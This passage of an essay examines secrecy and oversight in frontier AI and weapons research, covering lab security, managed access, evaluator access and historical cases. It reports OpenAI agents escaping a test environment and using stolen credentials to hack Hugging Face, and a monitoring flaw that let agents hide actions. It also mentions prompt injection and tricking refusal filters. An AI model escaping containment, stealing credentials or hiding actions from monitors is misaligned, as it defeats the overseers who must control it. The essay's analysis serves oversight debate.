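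Neither figure measures leaks, because a follower could catch up in seven months by reading published papers, doing good research, hiring a rival's staff, distilling its model or stealing from it. Aschenbrenner predicted that a few American laboratories would pull far ahead unless they leaked their methods. The short lag fits that prediction if the methods did leak, but it could also mean that they were never hard to find.

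The estimates also compare released models. If a company uses its best model internally for six months before selling it, its real lead is longer than the public one. And a follower can tune its model to score well on familiar tests, which makes it look closer to the leader than it is.

The lag does help show what better security could be worth. Seven months can be treated as the expected life of a secret that outsiders can get either through leaks or by catching up in other ways. If leaks make up a tenth of the combined rate, ending them would lengthen the lead to about 7.8 months. If they make up half, ending them would double the lead to 14 months. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows which share is closer to the truth, and perhaps nobody inside them does either.

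### State-grade security and its costs

Aschenbrenner wants AI companies to protect their work as governments protect weapons designs. He calls for data centers with no connection to outside networks, and for all research staff to work in secure rooms like those intelligence agencies use. Staff would undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran. He doubts that private companies could do this alone, because only governments know how other states attack and can threaten leakers with prison.

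He points to trading firms such as Jane Street as evidence that businesses can keep ideas secret. People told him that an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage, yet the firms keep their edge. But in April 2024, two months before he published, Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer for allegedly taking a valuable strategy. The parties later settled. Many trading firms also rely on long noncompete clauses, which companies in California can't use.

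*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that AI companies can't plausibly secure themselves against a superpower and should concentrate on keeping weights from terrorists and rogue states. The superpowers would deter each other by being ready to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. This deterrence requires some spying, since a state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. But it offers little protection against a gradual loss of methods, which would probably never be serious enough to provoke sabotage.

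The two positions are closer on weights than they seem. Aschenbrenner accepts that a company acting alone would probably fail against a determined China, and RAND's level 5 is a goal nobody has reached. Nevo told AI Frontiers that even level 5 would not require a whole company to work in secure rooms, because most staff don't need to read the weights of the most advanced model. That is reassuring about weights, but it doesn't help with methods, because researchers have to understand methods to improve them, just as Fuchs had to understand the bomb.

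Strict vetting would be especially damaging because so many AI researchers are foreign. AI Frontiers cites data from the think tank MacroPolo showing that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers, including those who work in China, took their first degree in China. Among those at American institutions, MacroPolo put the share at 38 percent in 2022, slightly more than the share who took their first degree in the United States. American security clearances generally require citizenship, so allowing only cleared staff to work on advanced models would exclude a large part of the workforce.

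Such a rule would have kept out Ding and Alfozan, who were permanent residents, but not Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, who were born in New York. Excluding people can also strengthen a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American clearance in 1950 because of alleged communist ties. The government kept him in the country for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the missile program. If a company dismissed its Chinese researchers, some of them would take what they know to the competitors it fears most.

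Security also slows research. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States would do better to work at 90 percent speed and keep its secrets than to work at full speed and have everything stolen, but these are not the only two possibilities. A company that slows by 10 percent loses about five weeks of progress a year. If leaks account for only a tenth of the rate at which rivals catch up, ending them would lengthen its lead by about three weeks, less than it loses in the first year. If they account for half, ending them would lengthen the lead by seven months, and the slowdown would be well worth accepting for several years. But he is right that one company can't easily accept the delay while its competitors refuse, and that many basic precautions would be little burden.

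By late 2026 companies were adopting some of these precautions without waiting for the government. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that AI firms were recruiting former intelligence officers, mostly at salaries from $200,000 to about $500,000. OpenAI already had Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board, and Anthropic had a former CIA deputy director on an advisory council. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices. Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence to watch for risks among its staff, and Meta's superintelligence team worked in a building that other employees could not enter.

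Mint describes training at OpenAI that uses the case of a friendly parent at a playground who turns out to be a spy. This should help staff recognize when a spy approaches them, and closed buildings reduce the number of people who overhear things. In a filing before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warned that it expected more job applicants with false identities, and that states or competitors might put pressure on staff. Former intelligence officers have experience with both problems, but they have no good way to deal with an engineer who simply resigns and joins a competitor.

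### AI agents as insiders

AI companies now also give sensitive access to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that writes code and runs experiments may need to read unpublished methods, so it is effectively an insider.

In some ways an AI agent is easier to control than an engineer. The company can record everything it does, give it only the files it needs for one task and erase its working memory afterwards, and the agent won't leave for a competitor. But an outsider may be able to mislead it with instructions hidden in a web page or document it reads, and it may also break rules on its own to finish a task.

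Copies of the same model also tend to fail in the same way, so a company may gain little by having one copy check another's work.

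## Giving dangerous information to a vetted few

An organization that guards its secrets from thieves may still need to share them with some outsiders. A public health laboratory may need to know which changes in a virus to look for, and a safety tester may need to examine an AI model before its release. Managed access means giving dangerous information or tools only to vetted users, under conditions.

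Someone has to decide who qualifies, how much each recipient gets, what recipients must promise in return and what happens if they break the promise. The possible penalties depend on what they received. A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can cut off a customer who misuses it by closing the account. If a scientist misuses a method she has learned, the provider can sue her or refuse to deal with her again, but she still knows the method.

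### Two influenza papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The experiments suggested that the virus could cause a pandemic. The details might help health agencies recognize dangerous strains in birds, but they might also help someone start a pandemic deliberately.

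The US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers before *Science* and *Nature* printed them. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would receive those details separately. The board could not enforce this advice, but both journals agreed to wait while the government worked out how to share the details.

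The government had no system for sharing the details this way and could not create one quickly. Nobody had decided who would hold them, who would judge a request from another country, or how to stop a recipient from passing them on. American export rules made sharing harder still, because they exempt basic research that scientists publish openly, but research with restricted circulation can lose the exemption. Publishing the methods could therefore be legally simpler than sending them to one vetted scientist in Vietnam.

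In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people together in Geneva, most of them flu researchers, and they favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks had supplied virus samples to foreign laboratories, and Indonesia had stopped doing so for a time because it thought others were getting the benefits. Withholding results from such countries might have revived that dispute and made it harder to track the virus.

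The board met again in March and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised papers made it clearer that the ferrets that caught the viruses through the air had survived, so the results looked less alarming than the first accounts had suggested. The majority also thought the details would not immediately help someone do harm and could help countries watch for dangerous mutations. The government had just introduced new rules for overseeing such research. One of the dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting had been arranged to produce this outcome. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

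The board had better reasons for its second decision than the lack of a distribution system, but without one it had to choose between publishing everything and telling almost nobody. Even with a system, the details might not have stayed secret for long. If 500 people had received them and each had leaked at the highest rate Grimes estimated, the chance of a leak within ten years would have been 71 percent. Reviewers and colleagues had also seen the papers, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011.

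### Access in tiers

Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his colleagues set up a distribution system before they published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous toxin or virus, using software that looks for similarities to known threats. The team used AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. These versions were meant to keep their harmful function while looking different, and the screening software missed many of them. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

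Before publishing, the team spent months working privately with screening companies to fix the software. After the fix, it caught about 97 percent of the altered versions judged most likely to work, though an attacker would need only one that it missed.

The paper describes the weakness and the general method openly. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code in tiers based on how dangerous they are. Under the plan, material can move to a lower tier if it becomes less dangerous. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and if approved, they sign an agreement on its use. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the service going. In 2012, the government was still trying to work out how to run such a system while two finished papers waited.

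The material was also better suited to restricted sharing than the flu papers were. In Bostrom's terms, the team restricted a data hazard and published the idea. A policymaker needs only the conclusion, not the thousands of test cases that a company needs to improve its software. The dangerous details in the flu papers were few enough for a reader to remember, and some of the people who most needed them worked in countries that would have had to apply to Washington for access.

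Tiered access to this data probably offers only modest protection, because the team made it with AI tools that anyone could download. A skilled outsider who reads the paper could produce similar data without asking IBBIS. The restriction mainly stops people who could use the data but not create it. It also relies on vetting a person's employer and stated purpose, and Bruce Ivins, the army anthrax researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 letters, would have passed both checks.

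### Safety research that may also speed up AI

AI safety researchers are less sure what to restrict. Someone who understands why a model behaves badly may also understand how to make it more capable, and often nobody can tell in advance which use will matter more.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, adopted one of the strictest policies. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its new results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them. Soares worried that basic insights into how minds work could speed up dangerous AI. He also wanted researchers to pursue ideas without first asking whether they would be safe to share, and to spend less time explaining unfinished work to outsiders.

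Outsiders then had little way to judge the work. Secrecy also separated people within MIRI. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher there, wrote in 2021 that staff were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone on a secret project to reveal that it existed. This protects secrets well, but colleagues who could find a mistake in an argument never hear it.

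At the end of 2020, MIRI said that the research it had begun under this policy had largely failed. It later moved most of its effort to policy work and to warning the public, neither of which can be done in secret. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, because the problem was extremely hard and open research has not solved it either. But other researchers couldn't learn much from the unpublished attempts, and may have repeated some of them.

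Private circulation is a less extreme policy. Conjecture's rules, for example, let staff share some findings with a second laboratory. Soares argued for private circulation in 2023 in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supported interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, but thought that people should stop publishing it once they learned enough to advance the most capable systems. Private circulation also suits safety tests, because a model may be trained on a published test and learn to pass it without becoming safer.

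Soares had some reason to worry. In 2022 researchers designing an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models, drew on interpretability research on how models copy patterns from earlier in a text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, had a much larger effect. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 as safety research. Five years later OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT helpful enough for a mass audience, which set off a surge of investment. Christiano has argued that the research sped up AI only modestly, because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful.

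The opposite policy is to publish safety methods and keep capability methods private. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less in general but share more of its safety research, and Anthropic has said that it generally avoids publishing work that would advance capabilities. The main argument is that a safety method prevents a disaster only if whoever builds the dangerous system knows about it, and a small circle of trusted researchers can't be sure which company that will be. Publication also attracts newcomers to a small field and lets critics find mistakes. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan favored publishing by default, with exceptions for findings that clearly help capabilities.

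A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose publishing a finding would save safety researchers six months of work but bring dangerous AI two months closer, for a net gain of four months. Sharing it privately with people who do a third of all safety work would gain two months if none of them leaked it, so publishing is better. But if publishing would bring dangerous AI five months closer, it would gain only one month, and sharing privately would be better. The two policies are equal if publishing brings dangerous AI four months closer.

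People who favor publication usually think safety findings do little to advance capabilities, or that capability researchers would soon find the same things anyway. Those who favor private circulation think the most important safety findings will also be the most useful for capabilities. The first view seems closer to the truth for ordinary papers, because most have had no visible effect on commercial models. But a few papers with large effects could outweigh many harmless ones, and researchers might not recognize those few before publishing them.

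### AI models for approved users

In 2026 AI companies began to apply managed access to whole models. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would not sell the model to the general public. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. All of them were to use it for defense and share what they learned. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for this use.

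The aim was to let defenders repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Mozilla said that month it had used the model to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in a new version of Firefox. But Anthropic chose the recipients, and most of the leading partners were large American companies. A hospital that used software from one of them would benefit once the repair arrived, but a hospital with old or neglected software might get nothing.

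Bloomberg reported on April 21 that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos without authorization since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for a contractor and had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's other models. The group reportedly guessed Mythos's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. Its members said they had not used it for hacking, and Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems. The weak point was a contractor's account that nobody had counted as a way to reach Mythos, and none of the approved organizations seems to have leaked access.

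At the end of April, the British government's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on its tests of hacking ability. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to paying customers, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Approved users therefore had only weeks before another company had a comparable model. That is enough time to fix many flaws in a browser that updates itself, but much too little for equipment that engineers have to replace by hand.

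OpenAI used a different arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, which it classed on September 1 as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the highest on its scale. According to Axios, OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Other customers could use the model for ordinary work, but it refused advanced hacking requests. OpenAI planned to relax these safeguards for more defenders through a program called Daybreak.

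Far more people can benefit from a model like Astra than from one that is closed to the public. However, the only barrier between the public and the testers' level of access is software that decides which requests to refuse. A customer who tricks that software can get some of what the testers have without stealing the model's weights or being vetted. The company can watch for such attempts and close accounts, while IBBIS has less control once an approved scientist has downloaded its data.

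### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A company can let someone use a model without explaining how it works, but people who assess its safety may need that explanation. This led to a dispute at OpenAI. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate.

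Mint carries a *Wall Street Journal* account of the disagreements that followed. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher and OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, worried that METR would not see enough. METR also hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, on contract to help read the records of what the agents had done.

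Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can read it and look for signs of bad intentions. Korbak and his colleague Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability to read models' reasoning. Greenblatt and some OpenAI staff were concerned that a new architecture, the internal design of a model, might let it reason for longer without writing its steps down. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and by August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

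On September 1 the technology news site The Information claimed that a new technique had made Astra more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

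OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers because they had mishandled sensitive information. Its first statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, referred to policies on "accessing and handling" such information. On October 9, after the researchers had published a letter to the company's safety committees, OpenAI issued a longer note, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces. In it, OpenAI said that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, denied that it had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said that it generally kept individual employment matters private.

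The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and that nobody explained in writing what they had supposedly mishandled. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Both believe OpenAI dismissed them because of their safety work.

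Wang's case was different. She told the *Journal* that OpenAI had accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, that it had not done so, and that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company did not object to the access itself, which makes the reason for her dismissal harder to understand.

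Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and OpenAI has published no evidence that he or the three researchers did, so readers can't tell from the public record who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more about its models or its staff. The researchers may have broken a rule about approved channels without leaking anything. The spokeswoman said Signal was not approved, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They protect a conversation if someone steals the phone, but they also destroy evidence that could clear an innocent person.

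Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner, who has since argued for much stricter secrecy at AI companies, says OpenAI told him explicitly which action he was fired for, but he considers that reason a pretext.

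The lack of an explanation matters even if all three dismissals were justified. A punishment deters people from breaking a rule only if they know what the rule is. If they don't, cautious staff will avoid outsiders altogether, including the ones the company has asked them to help. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. The letter asked OpenAI to say clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations and to keep its promise to admit evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations.

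### What outside evaluators may see

That promise dated from September, when Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same, promising them "employee-like access". Evaluators had previously worked mostly with what a company chose to send them. For a 2025 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, and that METR had not judged whether withholding this evidence was appropriate.

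Anthropic announced new terms for the outside evaluator METR on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architectures remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's own practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover.

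Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers Anthropic has planned. Those in the lowest tier do narrowly defined work and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. This lets a company test an evaluator with less sensitive information first, though people who handle that well may still misuse more sensitive information later.

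OpenAI had already run a trial from July 21 to August 11, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices it issued never left the premises. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

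These findings are good evidence for giving evaluators access, because an outsider could not easily have discovered such flaws from the public version of a model. But the evaluators also had to learn exactly how an agent could escape notice, which a rogue agent or a spy would want to know. OpenAI could reasonably keep that part out of the public report, at least until it had fixed the flaws. However, readers could not find out what OpenAI had removed, so they could not tell whether it was hiding dangerous details or embarrassing ones.

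On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will examine training, tests and OpenAI's internal use of the models for signs that the models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior. Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor training and find faults, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

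| Evaluator and company | People and time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No model architectures, customer data or privileged material |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, trial | Two people, three weeks | Public summary only, with redactions they could not disclose |
| METR at OpenAI, first new assessment | Not announced | Covers one large training run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to |
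| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further requests. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will give an uncensored report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

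Limits on which employees evaluators can talk to may matter as much as limits on which files they can see. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. An employee who knows about a problem can tell an evaluator where to look, but is less likely to if a manager will hear about it, especially after the dismissals. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo can prove it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

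OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators and their planned work, but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. That seems fair. Evaluators who can publish the limits on their access are much more useful than evaluators who must pretend to have seen everything, but a six-week visit and a list of approved colleagues don't resemble an employee's access.

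Companies have reason to be careful, because evaluators are insiders too. If 30 employees already know a method and each has a 5 percent chance of joining a competitor in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 79 percent. Telling six evaluators who are equally likely to join a competitor raises that chance only to 84 percent. The greater danger is an evaluator who moves between companies, so OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Outsiders may also try to steal what evaluators know. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

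Withholding architectures is harder to judge. Anthropic keeps them from METR because it thinks they are especially likely to leak, and an architecture is indeed an idea that a person can remember. But the architecture also helps determine how much a model can reason without writing anything down, which was the danger the dismissed researchers warned about. Without the design, METR can still test whether a model's written reasoning matches its actions, but it will find it harder to tell how much of the reasoning is unwritten, or whether the next design will make the problem worse.

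A company could disclose only part of its design. It might tell evaluators how much computation a model can do between written steps, or let a single evaluator inspect the architecture on site and report only whether it makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Even this limited disclosure could help a competitor by showing which approach the company had chosen. But if every leading company disclosed the same kind of information about its own models, none would have to reveal more than its rivals, and each could check whether the others were keeping a promise to avoid designs that make reasoning unreadable.

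All of these arrangements depend on the company's consent. Each company selects its own evaluators, and OpenAI also decides what most of its evaluators may examine. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four evaluators is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules.

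## When the people in control are the ones who defect

An evaluator who works inside a company with its leaders' permission can do little if those leaders turn against the purpose they announced. Tighter secrecy makes this worse because, although fewer people are in a position to defect, each of them controls more of the secret and has fewer colleagues who can see what they do with it.

Telling fewer people about a technology makes a leak less likely, but it also makes it less likely that someone will report leaders who misuse it. The formula for leaks gives both probabilities. Suppose 50 people know a company's methods, and each has a 1 in 500 chance per year of taking them to a rival. The chance of a leak within five years is 39 percent. If the company tells only 10 people, the chance falls to 10 percent. Now suppose the leaders start to misuse the technology, and each person who knows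 about it has a 10 percent chance of reporting them. The chance that nobody reports them is about half a percent with 50 people and 35 percent with 10.

The real gap is probably wider, because a leader planning an abuse will keep the ten people least likely to object.

### Abuse and gradual change

Some leaders defect deliberately. An official who turns a secret surveillance system on his political opponents knows he is breaking the rules. He has to hide the records or find colleagues who will, and logs and audits can expose him.

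A project's purpose may change gradually without anyone breaking a rule. New owners want a return on their money, or a new government decides it has different enemies, and each decision looks like a small adjustment to the last. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that encouraged its researchers to publish. It now has outside investors and keeps its most important methods secret, although a nonprofit foundation still formally controls it. People disagree about whether these changes betrayed the founding purpose or were the only way to pay for it.

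Staff may not notice such a change, because many of them joined after the earlier steps. Outsiders who supported the original purpose would be more likely to object, but secrecy keeps them from seeing it. An audit for broken rules won't find the change either, so someone has to compare what the organization does now with what it was set up to do.

### What Congress knew about the bomb

The Manhattan Project shows how secrecy weakens oversight even when nobody is plotting. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, reports that seven of the 531 members of Congress knew about the project, including the leaders of both parties in each chamber, contrary to the common belief that none did. They hid the project's funding in the Army's budget, mostly under "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production", and the House leaders agreed to tell a few colleagues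 on the appropriations committee not to question it. By the end of 1946 the project had spent almost $2.2 billion.

Other members noticed that a very large project was under way. In February 1945 the under secretary of war, Patterson (1945), wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that Congress was growing impatient. The project employed 120,000 people, but members could learn nothing official about it and had heard rumors of great waste. Patterson had just asked one subcommittee for more money while declining to answer several of its questions.

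Albert Engel, a Republican on another spending subcommittee, said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project himself, and that Engel had been indiscreet even to dictate a letter about it to a stenographer. He then advised his superior, Henry Stimson, to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel could use those figures to judge whether the Army had overpaid for roads, but they would not help him judge whether it should be building the bomb.

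Even in a group of seven, one member apparently told a journalist the secret. In Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson repeats the story as told by Sam Rayburn, the House speaker. Rayburn came across the two talking and told the journalist that a good American would not write about it, and the journalist didn't.

Harry Truman, then a senator, began an inquiry that threatened to expose the Manhattan Project, but dropped it when Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to. He still knew little about the project as vice president, and received a full briefing only after Roosevelt died in April 1945, less than four months before the United States used the bomb.

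Hiding the project from most of Congress was defensible while Germany might have been close to a bomb, and telling leaders of both parties was better than telling only the president's allies. But the seven leaders had approved a budget and promised not to discuss it, so they could hardly ask an independent expert whether the project still made sense. Once it was clear that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, almost nobody outside the project could ask whether its purpose had changed, and even the vice president knew far less about the bomb than Soviet intelligence did.

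### Making policy without the numbers

After the war, the number of American bombs was a closely guarded secret. Truman learned it only in April 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission left the figure out of its written report and told him aloud that the country had only a few bombs, none of them assembled. Until then, his officials could base their policy toward the Soviet Union on an arsenal that barely existed. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, a forum essay based on work by historians, describes top officials outside the commission, including Truman, who did not know the size of the stockpile as it grew. Because of the 1947 briefing, that description is too strong for Truman's whole presidency.

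In the 1950s the problem was too many weapons. Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, did not share what it knew about Soviet targets, so it could dismiss outside analysts who criticized its plans. The military services and agencies each kept their own secrets and duplicated one another's planning. Nobody gave the planners a war aim they could use to work out how many weapons were enough. According to the essay, the arsenal grew from about 1,000 weapons to about 18,000 by 1960.

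Secrecy was only one cause of this growth, along with fear of the Soviet Union and competition between the services, but it also protected the plans from criticism. In November 1960 President Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, and a small team of outsiders to examine the plans with full access. Within days they concluded that the plans called for far more destruction than necessary. They had no power to correct them, and the military put the plans into effect the next year largely unchanged.

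### Errors that powerful people protect

In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz separates ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished errors", which powerful people protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack a cherished error in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, the critics usually work for the people they would have to criticize, and they can't ask outsiders for support. The dispute then becomes a political contest, even if both sides argue in scientific terms.

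Kantrowitz's main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. The plan could work only if the defense could tell warheads from decoys. Research on this was secret, so the public had to choose between experts who each claimed to know things they could not reveal. Kantrowitz proposed small, unclassified research programs on the underlying science, with no links to the secret research. Their researchers could not give away American decoy designs because they would never have seen them.

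Kantrowitz found support for this idea in the NSA's complaints about academic cryptography. The agency feared that a handful of mathematicians would publish discoveries that foreign governments' secret programs had missed. He reasoned that if those programs missed such discoveries, secret American programs probably did too.

Kantrowitz accepts that secrecy can work for a short time in a new organization, because its recruits still have the habits of open science. He thinks these habits decay as people learn to use secrecy to advance themselves. He gives little evidence that this decay is inevitable, and admits that researchers like him are biased toward openness. The NSA had worked in secret for more than twenty years by the mid-1970s and was still well ahead of academic codebreakers. Many companies also develop products in secret without obvious harm, perhaps because customers eventually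 show them their mistakes. Customers can't do this for an AI model that a company uses only internally.

### Secrecy as regulation

In the 1990s Congress set up a commission on government secrecy, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) describes secrecy as a form of government regulation that the public cannot inspect. People can read an ordinary regulation and object to it, but Moynihan told the Senate that under secrecy, citizens do not even know that the government is regulating them (*Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan*, 1997).

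The commission counted about two million government employees and one million people in industry who could classify information. Outside nuclear energy, no law defined what they could make secret. Moynihan said they created roughly 400,000 new secrets in 1995 at the Top Secret level alone. That figure overstates the problem, because only 21,871 of these were original decisions to classify. The rest applied the label to material derived from existing secrets.

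The commission also found that loyal officials almost routinely leaked secrets to win policy arguments, which gave "a huge advantage to the least scrupulous players". An official who obeyed the rules could not publicly correct a misleading leak. The commission concluded that the government could better protect its most important secrets if it kept fewer secrets overall.

It proposed a law under which secrets would expire after ten years unless an agency showed that they still needed protection. After thirty years, an agency could keep a secret only by showing that its release would cause harm. The law would also state that it gave officials no authority to withhold information from Congress. Expiry dates help guard against gradual changes of purpose, because someone regularly has to explain why the secrecy is still needed. But ten years would be far too long for AI, where a leading model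 can be outdated within months.

Moynihan introduced a bill with Senator Jesse Helms, but it did not become law. Almost twenty years later, Tom Blanton told Congress that most of what the commission recommended had never happened (*National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*, 2016).

### Power without cooperation

Leaders of secret projects have so far needed many people to cooperate, and people trying to seize power have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within days.

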